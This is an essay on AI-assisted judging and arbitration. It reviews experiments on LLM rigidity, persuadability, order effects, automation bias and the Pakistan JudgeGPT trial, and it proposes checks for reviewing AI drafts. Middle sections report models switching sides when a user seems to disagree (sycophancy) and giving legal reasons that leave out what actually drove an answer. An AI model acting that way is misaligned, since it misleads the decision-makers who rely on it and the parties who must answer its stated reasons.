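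In an earlier experiment, *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 federal judges had already decided. Posner and Saran varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy did not. The judges showed the opposite pattern, while law students in the same experiment behaved like GPT-4o. Posner and Saran tried several prompts to make the model decide more like a judge, but none worked.

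They did not conclude that GPT-4o was the better judge. They wrote that "the apparent weakness of human judges is actually a strength", because judges can depart from a rule when following it would lead to a bad outcome. Norton, a US bankruptcy judge, quotes this passage. They also argued that GPT-4o decided much as students did, so anyone who thinks it judges better than professionals must think students do too.

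This defence suits some departures from the law better than others. Softening a harsh rule may be good judgment, but deciding a war crimes appeal partly by how likeable the defendant seems is much harder to justify. A party with a clear rule on its side is entitled to rely on it, and an LLM that applies the rule consistently could help a judge notice an unintended departure.

### Rules and justice

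In *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, Katz and Zamir (2026) studied the conflict between rules and fairness through six experiments, which used short invented cases and comprised about 50,000 decisions. They compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and with legal professionals, including judges.

People weighed the rule against the justice of the particular case, but the LLMs largely ignored justice when instructed to follow the law, in both their reasoning and their decisions. When instructed to decide according to justice, they disregarded the legal rules. They became somewhat less rigid when Katz and Zamir asked them to consider sympathy for the parties or to predict what a judge would decide, but they remained far more rigid than people. Their decisions also varied much less than people's did, which is usually a virtue, although a consistent decision-maker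 also repeats its mistakes.

In the oven dispute, this pattern could make the result depend on how the prompt is worded. If the arbitrator asks what the contract requires, the LLM will probably favour Norwood, because nobody signed anything. If the arbitrator asks for a just result, it may favour Calder, which took Norwood's own manager at his word. Many legal systems have doctrines between these positions, which stop a party from insisting on a signature after it has led the other side to rely on an informal promise. To apply such a doctrine, the arbitrator has to judge how far Calder relied on the manager and whether that was reasonable. An LLM that treats law and fairness as alternatives may not help much with that judgment.

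### When the better advocate wins

In the choice-of-law experiment, only one answer counted as correct. But many disputes that reach a hearing have good arguments on both sides, and the quality of the advocacy can then matter. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) measured how much that quality influences an LLM.

The study used 15 real appeals in which at least one judge had dissented, five each from the US federal appeals courts, the Court of Appeal of England and Wales and the Irish Supreme Court. Four LLMs (GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) acted as advocates and wrote 1,200 arguments of up to 300 words, covering both sides of every case. Twenty LLM set-ups acted as judges, some of them using the same model with more or less time to reason. For each decision, a judge received the legal question, a summary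 of the facts and one argument for each side, written by different advocates, and then named a winner. The judges made about 24,000 such decisions in the main experiment.

Since each advocate appeared at random on either side, the merits of the cases should even out. If the quality of the argument made no difference, each advocate would win half the time. Suttle and Lillis measure the departure from that:

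persuadability = |m₁ − m₂| ÷ 2n

Here m₁ and m₂ are each advocate's wins, and n is the number of contests between them. If one advocate wins 75 of 100 contests and the other wins 25, persuadability is 50 ÷ 200, or 0.25. This is the difference between the stronger advocate's 75% win rate and an even 50%.

Every judge was persuadable. Averaged across all pairs of advocates, the stronger one won 58% to 71% of the time, depending on the judge. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest (usually GPT-5.1 against GPT-4o), it won 63% to just over 90% of the time. The table converts the results for six of the judges into win rates. Its last column comes from a follow-up test in which the researchers reversed the order of the parties and their arguments.

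| LLM acting as judge | Stronger advocate wins, on average | Strongest advocate beats weakest | Result changes when the parties swap places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (3.1 Pro in the last column) | 61% | 67% | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 61% | 72% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% | 73% | 18% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 69% | 90% | 16% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 62% | 72% | 35% |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 59% | 63% | 58% |

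GPT-5 nano, a small and cheap model, changed its decision more often than not when the parties swapped places. Clever advocacy seems to sway it less than the other models, probably because it could hardly tell the arguments apart. Low persuadability is therefore a good sign only in a model that also gives stable answers.

The right to be heard would be pointless if no argument could move a judge, so some openness to persuasion is desirable, though Suttle and Lillis do not claim to know how much. They also did not test human judges, so we don't know whether these LLMs are easier to sway than the people they might advise. The cases were deliberately hard ones, on which appeal judges had disagreed, and advocacy should matter less where the law is clear.

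It would also be less worrying if the stronger advocates won because they made better legal points, but the evidence for this is modest. In one test, Suttle and Lillis had an advocate argue against itself, with only one version having the arguments from the real case. That version won more often in all eight match-ups, but its win rate ranged from 51% to 68%, and only one result was statistically significant.

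Two law graduates also compared 180 pairs of arguments. Both rated GPT-5.1 highest, as the LLM judges did. The LLM judges consistently found GPT-4o the least persuasive, but neither graduate rated it lowest. The LLMs may therefore respond to features that lawyers do not value. But the graduates agreed with each other on only 100 of the 180 pairs, which makes them a weak standard for comparison. Among the LLM judges, Alibaba's Qwen models favoured the side that made more separate points, while Gemini 3 Pro favoured the side that made fewer.

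### The order of the parties and the wording of the question

Across all 20 AI judges, reversing the order of the parties changed the winner in 11% to 58% of trials. Some models favored one position. Mistral Small, for example, chose the party that came first only 35% of the time. Others favored neither position consistently, but their answers still changed when the order was reversed.

Part of this may be randomness, because an LLM can answer the same question differently each time. To check, Suttle and Lillis asked each model to decide the cases repeatedly without any arguments. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its usual answer 97% of the time, so chance alone seems unlikely to explain why swapping the parties changed 18% of its results. A closer comparison would have repeated the same arguments in the same order, since two competing arguments may make a model less certain than the facts alone.

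Human judges, like LLMs, can be influenced by the order in which they see evidence. Wills, a psychologist who tests LLMs for this effect, cites research that found it among legal professionals, including judges, in criminal cases. An arbitrator can at least reread the file in a different order, and an LLM user can reorder the evidence and ask again in a minute.

The wording of the question also matters. In Katz and Zamir's experiments, replacing an instruction to follow the law with one to do justice changed which considerations the LLMs took into account. Earlier messages in the same conversation can also affect the answer. In another test, Suttle and Lillis had each model decide a case without any arguments, then presented GPT-5.1's argument for the opposite result, either as a fresh question or as a reply to the model's first answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its answer 11% of the time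 when the argument came as a fresh question and 55% of the time when it came as a reply. GPT-5.1 changed its answer less often when the argument came as a reply (11%) than when it came as a fresh question (17%).

Suttle and Lillis link Claude's reversals to sycophancy, the tendency of LLMs to agree with the user. An arbitrator could easily trigger it by accident. If the LLM first favours Norwood and the arbitrator replies with Calder's best argument, the LLM may switch sides mainly because the arbitrator seems to disagree. The arbitrator would then think Calder's argument had stood up to testing.

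### What this means for equality of arms

A party with a better lawyer has always had an advantage, and equality of arms does not forbid it. AI advice could make that advantage larger and harder for the other side to see. When GPT-5.1 judged cases that had divided real judges, the strongest advocate beat the weakest in 72% of contests. Suttle told Legal Futures, in *Groundbreaking test finds AI judges "too persuadable"*, that the more persuadable a decision-maker is, the more it favours those who can afford the best advocates.

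A party could also tailor its submissions to the LLM. In *Can Doctrine Harness Silicon Law Clerks?*, Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kruse (2026) expect lawyers to try to draft documents that trigger a favourable assessment. If Norwood knew which LLM the arbitrator used, it could run fifty versions of its argument through the same model and file the one that won most often. It couldn't test its argument this way on a human arbitrator. If only Norwood knew which model the arbitrator used, Calder could plausibly say that it was at a substantial disadvantage.

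But the same technology could help the weaker side. GPT-5.1, the strongest advocate in the study, is a commercial model that a small company could use for far less than the cost of a lawyer. If both parties had similar drafting help, the gap in quality would shrink, and so would its effect on the result.

The question also arises when AI only assists. Legal Futures reports that the UK's Lord Chancellor, David Lammy, has announced AI legal assistants for judges in the Crown Court, which hears serious criminal cases in England and Wales. Suttle responded that a model doing research and case analysis still shapes people's decisions, especially when they are short of time.

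### Giving the LLM the relevant doctrine

Giving an LLM an independent source of law is one way to make its legal view less dependent on advocacy. Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kruse tested this with 13 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights on freedom of assembly. They gave seven LLM set-ups the court's own short summary of the facts, written before the decision, and varied the legal material provided with it. Each set-up had to predict whether the court would find a violation and write the reasons.

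| Material added to the facts | Correct outcomes, average of all models |
|---|---|
| None | 73% |
| An outline of the legal test | 75% |
| Passages retrieved from the court's guide to the case law | 80% |
| Material from a map linking each step of the test to questions and precedents | 87% |
| Both the passages and the map material, side by side | 90% |
| Both, which GPT-5 had first combined into a plan for the analysis | 96% |

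The outline made no statistically significant difference. Telling an LLM to follow the steps of a legal test therefore seems to achieve little if it has no authorities to apply. In the best version, GPT-5 listed the questions to answer, the evidence on each and the relevant precedents, but was told not to suggest a result.

The models' reasons also became more like the court's. A quality score, based mostly on grades from other LLMs, rose from about 0.64 to 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 1. The models improved most at using precedent and showing where legal claims came from. Without retrieved material, they could state general principles but rarely cite the specific paragraphs that supported them.

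Simple retrieval, which adds legal material without organising it, can make a good model less accurate, though the averages don't show this. GPT-5, on its high reasoning setting, predicted 11 of the 13 outcomes correctly from the facts alone, but only 7 when it also received passages from the guide. Gemini 3 Pro made no errors in the choice-of-law experiment but predicted only 5 of the 13 outcomes unaided, so a high score on one legal task is weak evidence of how the same model will do on another.

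These accuracy figures probably overstate the LLMs' ability. The court finds a violation in most of its published judgments, so a model that always predicted one would often be right. Some of the models may also have been trained on the judgments. Engel and colleagues therefore included two older models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, whose training data ended before the court decided the cases. With passages retrieved from the guide, their accuracy rose from 77% and 64%, respectively, to 100%.

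Even with that check, the guide, which dates from 2025, may discuss some of the cases the models had to predict. If it does, the search would have given them the answers. An arbitrator with a new dispute would have no guide that discusses it. The experiment is therefore good evidence that organised legal material brings an LLM's reasoning closer to a court's, but less reliable evidence of how often the model would reach the right result in a new case.

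### Asking what words mean

When a contract or statute does not define a term, courts often give it its ordinary meaning, and they have traditionally used dictionaries to find it. Judge Kevin Newsom, of a US federal appeals court, proposed LLMs as another source in *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Co.* (2024). One question was whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. Newsom asked ChatGPT and described the exchange in a concurrence, a separate opinion by a judge who agrees with the result. *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, from the University of Chicago Law School, says he found the answer helpful, although the issue did not decide the case. Kieffaber (2026) calls him the first federal judge to raise the idea in writing.

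The argument for this use is fairly strong. LLMs learn from huge amounts of everyday text, so they may reflect how people use a word better than a dictionary does. Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kruse also consider LLMs promising for determining ordinary meaning, for the same reason.

Newsom returned to the subject later in 2024, in *United States v. Deleon*. The case involved the phrase "physically restrained" in the federal sentencing guidelines. The defendant had pointed a gun at a cashier without touching them. Newsom asked three chatbots the same question ten times each. The answers varied in wording but largely agreed on the core meaning.

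Pruss and Allen, in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, reject the claim that using an LLM to infer ordinary meaning makes judging more objective. They argue that it instead highlights how many discretionary decisions a judge must make to infer that meaning. The judge still has to choose a model, write a question, decide how much context to include and interpret the reply. Asking the same question ten times shows how much the answers vary for that wording, but not what a different wording would have produced.

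Suppose the manager had confirmed the delay in an email with his name typed at the end. The arbitrator could ask, "Is an email a signed document?" or "Has a person who types their name at the end of an email signed it?" Both are fair questions, but the second seems more likely to get a yes. Both leave out the fact that two companies wrote this contract and may have used "signed" more narrowly than most people would.

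With dictionaries, too, a judge can pick the one that suits, but both parties can look up the same entry years later, whereas a company may change or withdraw its LLM. Google withdrew Gemini 3 Pro before Suttle and Lillis had finished their experiments, so they had to use its successor for the rest. Newsom treats LLMs as one source among several. Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT replace judges?* describes an event where he and the other panellists agreed that an LLM should not be the final arbiter of a dispute.

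### Stated reasons and actual reasons

Even when an LLM's answer is correct, the reasons it gives may have little to do with how it produced that answer. An LLM calculates each piece of its answer from everything in the prompt, including legally irrelevant details such as which party comes first. If the user then asks why Norwood should win, the model generates its explanation in the same way. The explanation sounds like a court judgment because the model was trained on many of them, and it may or may not describe what produced the answer.

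Posner made this point in a lecture in April 2026, saying of AI systems that "it's not clear that the reasons are the motivations for their actual decisions". Asking an LLM to reason before it answers may help, but it does not guarantee that the stated reasons produced the answer. Suttle and Lillis told their LLM judges to think step by step and then name the winner on the last line, and occasionally the name seemed to contradict the reasoning above it. An influence that the reasoning leaves out is harder to notice than a contradiction. If a result changes when the parties swap places, their order helped to produce it, but the LLM will normally give legal reasons for both results without mentioning the order.

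Good reasons are also weak evidence of a correct result. In the human rights experiment, Engel and colleagues tested how well each answer's quality score separated right predictions from wrong ones. The result was 0.60, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The connection almost disappeared when the models received passages from the guide. An arbitrator therefore cannot safely assume that the better-written analysis reached the right conclusion.

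Judges can also decide by instinct and justify the result afterwards, as the American legal realists argued a century ago. Such a judge may be no more transparent than a machine. LLMs learn from these published justifications, which Posner calls the "official story" of law.

Having to write reasons can change what a person decides. According to Katz and Zamir's *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving*, requiring judges to give reasons is meant to constrain their discretion, encourage more careful thought and make them follow the law more strictly. A judge who cannot find a respectable reason for a first instinct may change the decision. In the paper's experiments with LLMs, however, requiring reasons had little effect on the results. If an arbitrator lets an LLM write the reasons, the award will still contain them, but writing them will have done little to improve the arbitrator's thinking or the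 model's output.

The gap also means that the duty to give reasons protects the losing party less. Suppose the LLM recommends a win for Norwood and explains that Calder never relied on the manager's promise. The arbitrator adopts both the result and the explanation. Calder can try to show that it did rely on the promise. But if the LLM favoured Norwood because Norwood's submissions were better written, Calder will be disputing a reason that did not decide the case, with no way to discover the real one.

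The arbitrator can fix this by testing the explanation against the evidence and the law, and by being willing to reject the result if the explanation fails.

### Testing an answer before relying on it

An arbitrator cannot tell from the published results how today's tools behave. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have released newer models since these experiments, replacing GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, and Gemini 2.5 and 3 Pro. Newer models may well be steadier. Choice-of-law scores rose from 50% for GPT-4.1 to 100% for GPT-5, and the larger models were generally harder to sway with a one-sided argument than the small ones. But every model that Suttle and Lillis tested changed some of its decisions when the parties swapped places.

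*An AI Playground for the Courts* (Martin, 2026) proposes a secure system, controlled by the judiciary, where judges could try out the leading models. In the meantime, an individual user can run three simple checks, each in a new conversation so that earlier answers don't influence later ones.

The first is to swap the order of the parties. The arbitrator gives the LLM Norwood's arguments and then Calder's, asks who should win, and repeats the question with Calder's arguments first. Running each order several times helps, because a single change could be due to chance. If Norwood wins only when its arguments come first, the LLM has no stable answer, and the arbitrator should disregard its recommendation.

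The arbitrator should also reword the question. "Did the parties validly change the delivery date?" and "Can Norwood still enforce the original date?" raise the same issue from opposite sides, so the answers should be consistent. The arbitrator could also ask the LLM what the contract requires, what would be fair and how a court would probably decide. If those answers differ, the case depends on how far the law allows an exception to the signature rule, and the parties' arguments on that point deserve more attention than the LLM's conclusion.

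Finally, the arbitrator can ask for the strongest case for the side that lost, including the evidence and legal authorities it depends on. However fluent the reply is, it helps only if it includes a specific point that the arbitrator can check. For example, if the model's earlier answer favoured Norwood, the reply might include the point that a party can lose the right to insist on a signature if the other side relied on that party's promise.

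An answer that passes all three checks may still be wrong, because an LLM can make the same mistake every time. No experiment described here measured whether these checks improve decisions. But the checks take only a few minutes, and the last one can be useful even when the LLM's conclusion is unreliable. In the oven dispute, it would lead the arbitrator to check the record for whether Calder had delayed its own production because of what the manager said.

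## Reviewing AI output before it becomes a decision

By this stage the arbitrator may have an AI summary of the evidence, an AI analysis of the law and a draft award. Nearly every rule on judicial AI, including the English and Quebec guidance and the AAA's rules, relies on a person to catch mistakes in such material. These rules protect the parties only if reviewers notice errors and act on them.

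Estimates of how often people accept wrong AI answers vary widely. *Cognitive surrender*, a trade column (Abioye, 2026), reports an experiment by Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton business school in which users accepted wrong but plausible answers 80% of the time. In a Spanish experiment on criminal cases, only 17% of participants did. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that the strength of automation bias appears to depend on the task, the interface and whether people have to answer for the result. Courts and arbitral institutions can change at least the last two.

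### Judging before or after seeing the AI's answer

The interface can be changed so that people decide before they see the AI's assessment. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) tested this in two experiments modelled on RisCanvi, a system that rates prisoners' risk of reoffending in Catalonia. Such systems usually show officials a rating, which they can confirm or modify without first stating their own view.

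In the first experiment, 150 laypeople in Spain read three short criminal cases, each with seven witness statements that all suggested guilt or all suggested innocence. A fictitious AI system rated the probability of guilt as high or low. It was right about the first two cases and wrong about the third. One group judged each case before seeing the rating, then confirmed or modified the rating. The other group confirmed or modified the rating first, then gave their own judgment. The table shows how many people judged the third case correctly.

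| | Judged first | Saw the AI's rating first |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgment, with no rating on the screen | 66.2% | 36.8% |
| Decision to confirm or modify the AI's rating | 43.2% | 34.2% |

The top row compares two groups of people. The left column follows one group, whose accuracy fell from 66.2% to 43.2% after they saw the wrong rating. That left them only slightly ahead of the other group, and the gap could easily be due to chance.

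Few people adopted the AI's answer. Of the 74 who judged first, 32 ended up with the correct rating and 10 with the wrong one. The other 32 chose "medium", a compromise between the witnesses' accounts and the AI's answer. This counted as an error in the experiment, but it was not an unreasonable response, since nobody had told the participants how accurate the system was. An arbitrator deciding whether Norwood's manager agreed to a later delivery date, however, cannot choose a middle answer.

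When the AI was right, seeing its rating first seemed to help. Of the participants who saw it first, 63.2% judged both of the first two cases correctly, compared with 35.1% of those who judged before seeing it. This benefit disappeared in the second experiment, which had 260 participants, nine cases with clearer evidence, and a 0-to-100 scale for people's own judgments.

Wrong ratings still did harm. When the witnesses pointed to innocence, people who had already seen a wrong rating put the probability of guilt at 28 on average, compared with 18 for people who had not. When the witnesses pointed to guilt, the averages were 71 and 80, respectively. Judging before seeing the AI's rating again failed to protect the final answer. After seeing the rating, only 31% of the people who had judged first were right in all three misleading cases, compared with 30% of the other group.

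These results support writing down a view before seeing the AI's recommendation, because when the AI is wrong, a view formed beforehand is more likely to be right than one formed afterward. They do not show that writing it down improves the final decision. The note is useful mainly for finding and examining cases where the AI changed someone's mind. Agudo and colleagues suggest using AI to give a second opinion after the human judgment, with another person or a committee resolving disagreements.

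Other research on the order of human and AI judgments is mixed. According to the review in *AI Watchdog* (2026), making people commit to an answer before they see the AI's advice reduces automation bias more reliably than explaining the advice. But three similar measures failed in an experiment on psychiatric assessments of violence risk, with 373 participants. In *First Impressions* (2026), a study of online shopping, AI summaries of customer reviews had the most influence when people saw them first. People who had already read the reviews often did not change their opinion.

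### Evidence from lawyers and judges

Laypeople may be a poor guide to how judges behave. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) cites research showing that experts tend to rely too little on advice, even when it is better than their own judgment, and novices too much. Judges' use of risk scores fits this pattern. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the first randomised trial of such scores with real judges, covering 1,891 cases. The judges followed the recommendation 70% of the time, and their error rates did not differ significantly from those of judges without scores. In Virginia, the scores' influence on sentencing decreased over time, the opposite of what one would expect from automation bias.

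A judge who disregards an AI tool's output has not necessarily reviewed it well. The same review reports that when Virginia judges departed from the recommended sentence, Black defendants tended to receive longer sentences. Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* describes a similar finding from a study of more than 50,000 Virginia convictions. Judges who used the risk scores imposed much less jail time overall but still appeared to discriminate against Black offenders.

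Experience also doesn't protect judges from being influenced by a number they have just seen. In *Playing dice with criminal sentences*, experienced legal professionals chose a sentence after seeing a prosecutor's demand. Their sentences moved toward the demand even when they had set it themselves by throwing dice, and the more experienced participants were affected as much as the less experienced ones. A high demand seemed to bring incriminating arguments to mind more easily. An AI draft that awards Norwood £300,000 could have the same effect on an arbitrator, even one who is sure they read it critically.

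The closest test of AI-assisted legal writing, which used about 100 upper-level law students at the University of Minnesota, complicates the advice to form a view first. According to Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, the students had 75 minutes to write a memo explaining an unfamiliar rule from five legal sources, and half of them used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They then had an hour to write a second memo, without AI, applying the rule to a client's problem. Finally, everyone had 20 minutes to revise the second memo with AI.

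The students who started with AI did 50% to 70% better on the first task, according to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*, and they also did better on the second, when nobody had AI. AI therefore helped them learn the law before they had formed an opinion. When they used it for a hurried final revision, it improved many of the weak memos but made some of the strong ones worse. An arbitrator could reasonably use AI to organise the material at the start and still write down a view before asking it who should win.

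Law360 Canada's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks* covers National Center for State Courts interviews with 13 American judges who adopted generative AI early. Several compared it to a judicial intern and only gave it questions whose general answer they already knew. This makes errors easier to spot, but it also excludes the unfamiliar questions on which judges most want help.

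### The Pakistan field experiment

The largest test with working judges took place in Pakistan, which has fewer than two judges per 100,000 people and a backlog of 2.26 million cases. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, built an assistant called JudgeGPT, which is not the subject of Ferrari and colleagues' paper of the same name. It combines OpenAI's GPT-4 models with a searchable collection of about 129,000 Pakistani judgments and statutes, and its answers link to the passages they cite. The researchers randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges, about half the country's total, to three groups:

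- 1,197 judges received the tool and training in how to use it;
- 180 judges received the tool and a general course on technology and law;
- 182 judges took the general course and did not receive the tool.

The tool training consisted of six 90-minute online sessions. Judges practised research, summarising and drafting, and the instructors repeatedly told them to check answers against the sources. The training greatly increased use of the tool. Judges who took it logged in about 56 times and sent 212 prompts on average, compared with about 10 logins and 25 prompts for judges who had the tool but took only the general course.

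Courts with more trained judges also resolved more cases. In the median district, where the first round of training included about a fifth of the judges, the increase was 1,848 cases a year, or 6.3%. This estimate is less direct than the usage figures, because court records cover whole districts rather than individual judges, and only one year of records was available after the training began.

The increase is also surprisingly large. If a fifth of the judges produced all of it, each must have resolved roughly 30% more cases (6.3% ÷ 20%), using a tool they opened once or twice a week. The judges did not report working longer hours. The direction of the effect held up in many statistical checks, but its size needs to be confirmed with data from later years.

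Training also led the judges to use the tool more to improve their own text and to summarise, and to ask it fewer open legal questions, whose answers take more work to check and are more likely to contain hallucinations. This may be the most useful finding for review, because it meant that fewer hard-to-check answers reached the judges, without relying on anyone's vigilance.

About a fifth of all prompts still asked the tool to do substantial parts of the judge's own job, such as assessing the right decision or writing an opinion with little input from the judge. *Pakistani judges give their verdict on JudgeGPT* (2026), an IEEE Spectrum article reposted by Telkom University, reports that training lowered this share. But a fifth of the 212 prompts per trained judge is about 42, which is more than the 25 prompts of all kinds per judge who took only the general course. Training can therefore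 make judges more careful each time they use the tool and still increase the total amount they delegate.

Indirect evidence suggests that judges wrote better opinions after receiving the tool and training. Mehmood and colleagues collected about 4,000 opinions that the judges submitted during their courses. They used GPT-5-mini to compare opinions by the same judge from before and after the training. It rated the later one better 59% of the time for judges with the tool and training, compared with 42% for judges without the tool. Two Pakistani lawyers who checked a sample agreed with the model on 71% of pairs and with each other on 73%.

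The later opinions contained more AI-generated text, so one GPT model was partly grading another's output. The lawyers' agreement makes it less likely that this explains the whole result. A grader who reads only the opinion also cannot tell whether it describes the evidence correctly or leaves out a defence. The experiment did not measure how many of JudgeGPT's errors the judges caught, and according to Telkom University, the researchers did not report how often it hallucinated.

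### Why appeal rates are a weak measure of fairness

The other evidence on quality is that appeals did not increase. For a typical difference in exposure between districts, the rate fell by about 0.15 appeals per 1,000 resolved cases, less than 1% of the average rate. The fall was not statistically significant under the strictest corrections for testing several outcomes at once, but it suggests that the extra decisions did not cause a large increase in complaints.

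These were appeals to other judges within the trial courts. Reversals by Pakistan's High Courts would be more informative, because a reversal means that a second court found something wrong, but they may take several years. The extra cases may also have been simpler than average. If the tool mainly helped judges clear uncontested cases that nobody would appeal, the number of appeals per 1,000 cases would fall even if judgments in difficult cases had become worse.

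A party cannot appeal an error it does not know about, such as an omission in the AI summary the judge used. Appeals also take money and time, so a low appeal rate may mean that losing parties cannot afford them.

Better-written judgments could reduce appeals without being more accurate. Researchers had LLMs write judgments for the qualifying exam of Poland's National Board of Appeal. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) reports that every model scored zero for its use of legal provisions, even though the judgments looked formally correct to the expert jury at first glance. A losing party without a lawyer is unlikely to be better than the jury at noticing such errors.

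People may also be satisfied with minimal human review. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) asked 7,651 participants to rate the fairness of sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. Participants rated algorithmic decisions as less fair than human ones. The gap closed when a person reviewed the algorithm's recommendation and had the final say, even if the review was minimal, though for some groups it closed only partly. A court that measured fairness by complaints or satisfaction could therefore get good results even if its reviewers did little more than sign off on the algorithm's recommendations.

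Auditing a random sample of decisions against their case files is a better test, because it does not depend on the losing party noticing an error. The Los Angeles researchers found defective default judgments this way.

### How many errors survive review

The number of errors that end up in decisions depends on the tool and the reviewers together:

wrong outputs that survive = number of outputs × AI's error rate × share of errors that reviewers miss

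Suppose a court produces 1,000 AI-assisted drafts a month. If 5% contain a serious error and reviewers miss a fifth of those, 10 faulty drafts become decisions each month (1,000 × 0.05 × 0.2). The other rows of the table show what happens if the court doubles its output without hiring anyone. Those figures are also invented.

| Situation | Drafts per month | AI's error rate | Errors missed | Faulty decisions |
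|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enough time for review | 1,000 | 5% | 20% | 10 |
| Twice the volume, half the time per draft | 2,000 | 5% | 40% | 40 |
| The same, with a better tool | 2,000 | 2.5% | 40% | 20 |
| The same, after reviewers come to trust the better tool | 2,000 | 2.5% | 70% | 35 |

Doubling the volume quadruples the number of faulty decisions, because there are twice as many errors and reviewers miss twice the share of them. At double the volume, a tool with half the error rate still leaves the court with more faulty decisions than before. The tool may also lose much of its advantage if reviewers check less carefully because they seldom find errors.

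Time pressure is a realistic concern. The average judge in the Pakistan experiment decided 115 cases a month and spent about 16 hours a week on legal research and writing, or roughly 37 minutes per case. Opening ten authorities at two minutes each would take more than half of that time.

The formula treats all errors alike, but reviewers catch some kinds much more easily than others. Suppose 30 of the 50 faulty drafts in the first row cite an invented case and 20 leave out a party's argument. If reviewers miss 10% of the invented cases and 70% of the omissions, 17 faulty drafts survive, of which 14 are omissions. Training reviewers to spot fake citations could eliminate at most the other 3.

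Small error rates also add up within a single decision. If an award contains 40 AI-written statements of fact or law, 2% of such statements are wrong, and the arbitrator misses a quarter of the errors, each statement has a 0.5% chance of being wrong in the final version. The award then has about an 18% chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.995⁴⁰), assuming the errors are independent.

Reviewers can also replace a correct output with a wrong one, which the formula leaves out. If they make 1% of the 950 correct drafts in the first row wrong, they add nine or ten faulty decisions, almost as many as the errors they miss. A fair test of review therefore has to count harmful changes as well as missed errors.

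### A procedure for reviewing a draft

Review works best when checking an answer takes less effort than producing it. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only under that condition. A reviewer can easily follow a link to a quoted page, but finding out whether a 3,000-page file contains evidence that the draft ignores is almost as hard as writing the draft. A good procedure therefore has reviewers spend most of their time looking for omitted evidence.

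The arbitrator first reads the parties' submissions and main exhibits, then writes down a provisional view before seeing any AI recommendation. A few lines per issue are enough to record who seems to be right, on what evidence, and what would change the arbitrator's mind. In the oven case, the note might read: "Loss: leaning towards Calder. Manager's January message suggests the floor wasn't ready. Check what the builders said." If the AI draft then finds for Norwood on loss, the arbitrator knows which evidence to reread. The note must remain provisional because people tend to favour information that confirms what they already think.

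The arbitrator then has to open every legal authority in the draft, read the relevant passage, confirm that it supports the proposition and check that no later decision has overruled it. Finding the case in a database only proves that it exists. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) described asking a commercial legal tool whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity as a defence. The tool gave a reasonable-sounding answer but cited a case that did not support it.

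Every finding of fact also needs a source in the record, and the arbitrator should read that source itself, not the AI summary of it. The draft's statement that the plant manager had no authority to agree to changes might rest on his contract, on testimony or on nothing. Courts have already issued orders that contain invented facts. If the arbitrator finds no support for the statement, the arbitrator has to remove it, even if it sounds plausible and the result seems right.

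Tracing each finding back to the record cannot reveal what the draft omits, so the arbitrator also has to list each side's claims and defences from their own submissions and find where the draft addresses each one. Calder's second defence would be on the list but missing from the draft. This may take less than an hour for an ordinary dispute, and it is the only step here that reliably catches an omitted argument.

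A court or arbitral institution can measure how well its reviewers check AI drafts by planting errors in them. It would use drafts from closed cases, so that no planted error ends up in a real decision, and ask reviewers to check them under normal conditions. The errors should include an invented case, a real case with its holding reversed, a finding without evidence and a missing defence. Some drafts should contain no errors, to show whether reviewers change things that were right. If reviewers catch 30 of 40 planted errors, their estimated miss rate is 25%, although with so few errors the true rate could be anywhere from about 14% to 40%.

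None of the experiments described here tested planted errors on judges. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026), which surveyed 380 Indian law students, offers mild support for the idea. Students who had come across fabricated citations said they checked AI output more often. However, they were describing their own habits, and careful students may be more likely to notice fabrications in the first place.

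The time allowed for these steps should depend on how many statements there are to check rather than on how quickly the AI wrote them. Checking a draft with 12 authorities and 40 findings would take two hours and 20 minutes at five minutes per authority and two per finding, plus perhaps an hour for the list of arguments. The Minnesota researchers advise lawyers not to use AI when they are tired or under artificially tight deadlines, which is when the temptation to use it is strongest.

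AI drafting can leave judges time to review the output. Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* reports that Judge Rodriguez, after writing a 130-page ruling in the ordinary way, had an AI tool draft the findings of fact. He estimated that AI could have cut the parties' wait from ten months to two, including time to check the draft. He already knew the case thoroughly by then, so a judge who starts with the AI draft may need longer. The estimate also depends on the court spending some of the saved time on checking instead of filling it all with new cases.

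### How rubber-stamping shows

Near-total agreement with the tool is the best-known warning sign. Officials who use RisCanvi disagree with it only 3.2% of the time, according to figures cited by Agudo and colleagues, although only 18% of the prisoners it rates as high-risk go on to reoffend. The ratings could be sound, since a prisoner can be a much higher risk than average and still be unlikely to reoffend. But the tool's predictions are far less certain than the officials' rate of disagreement suggests.

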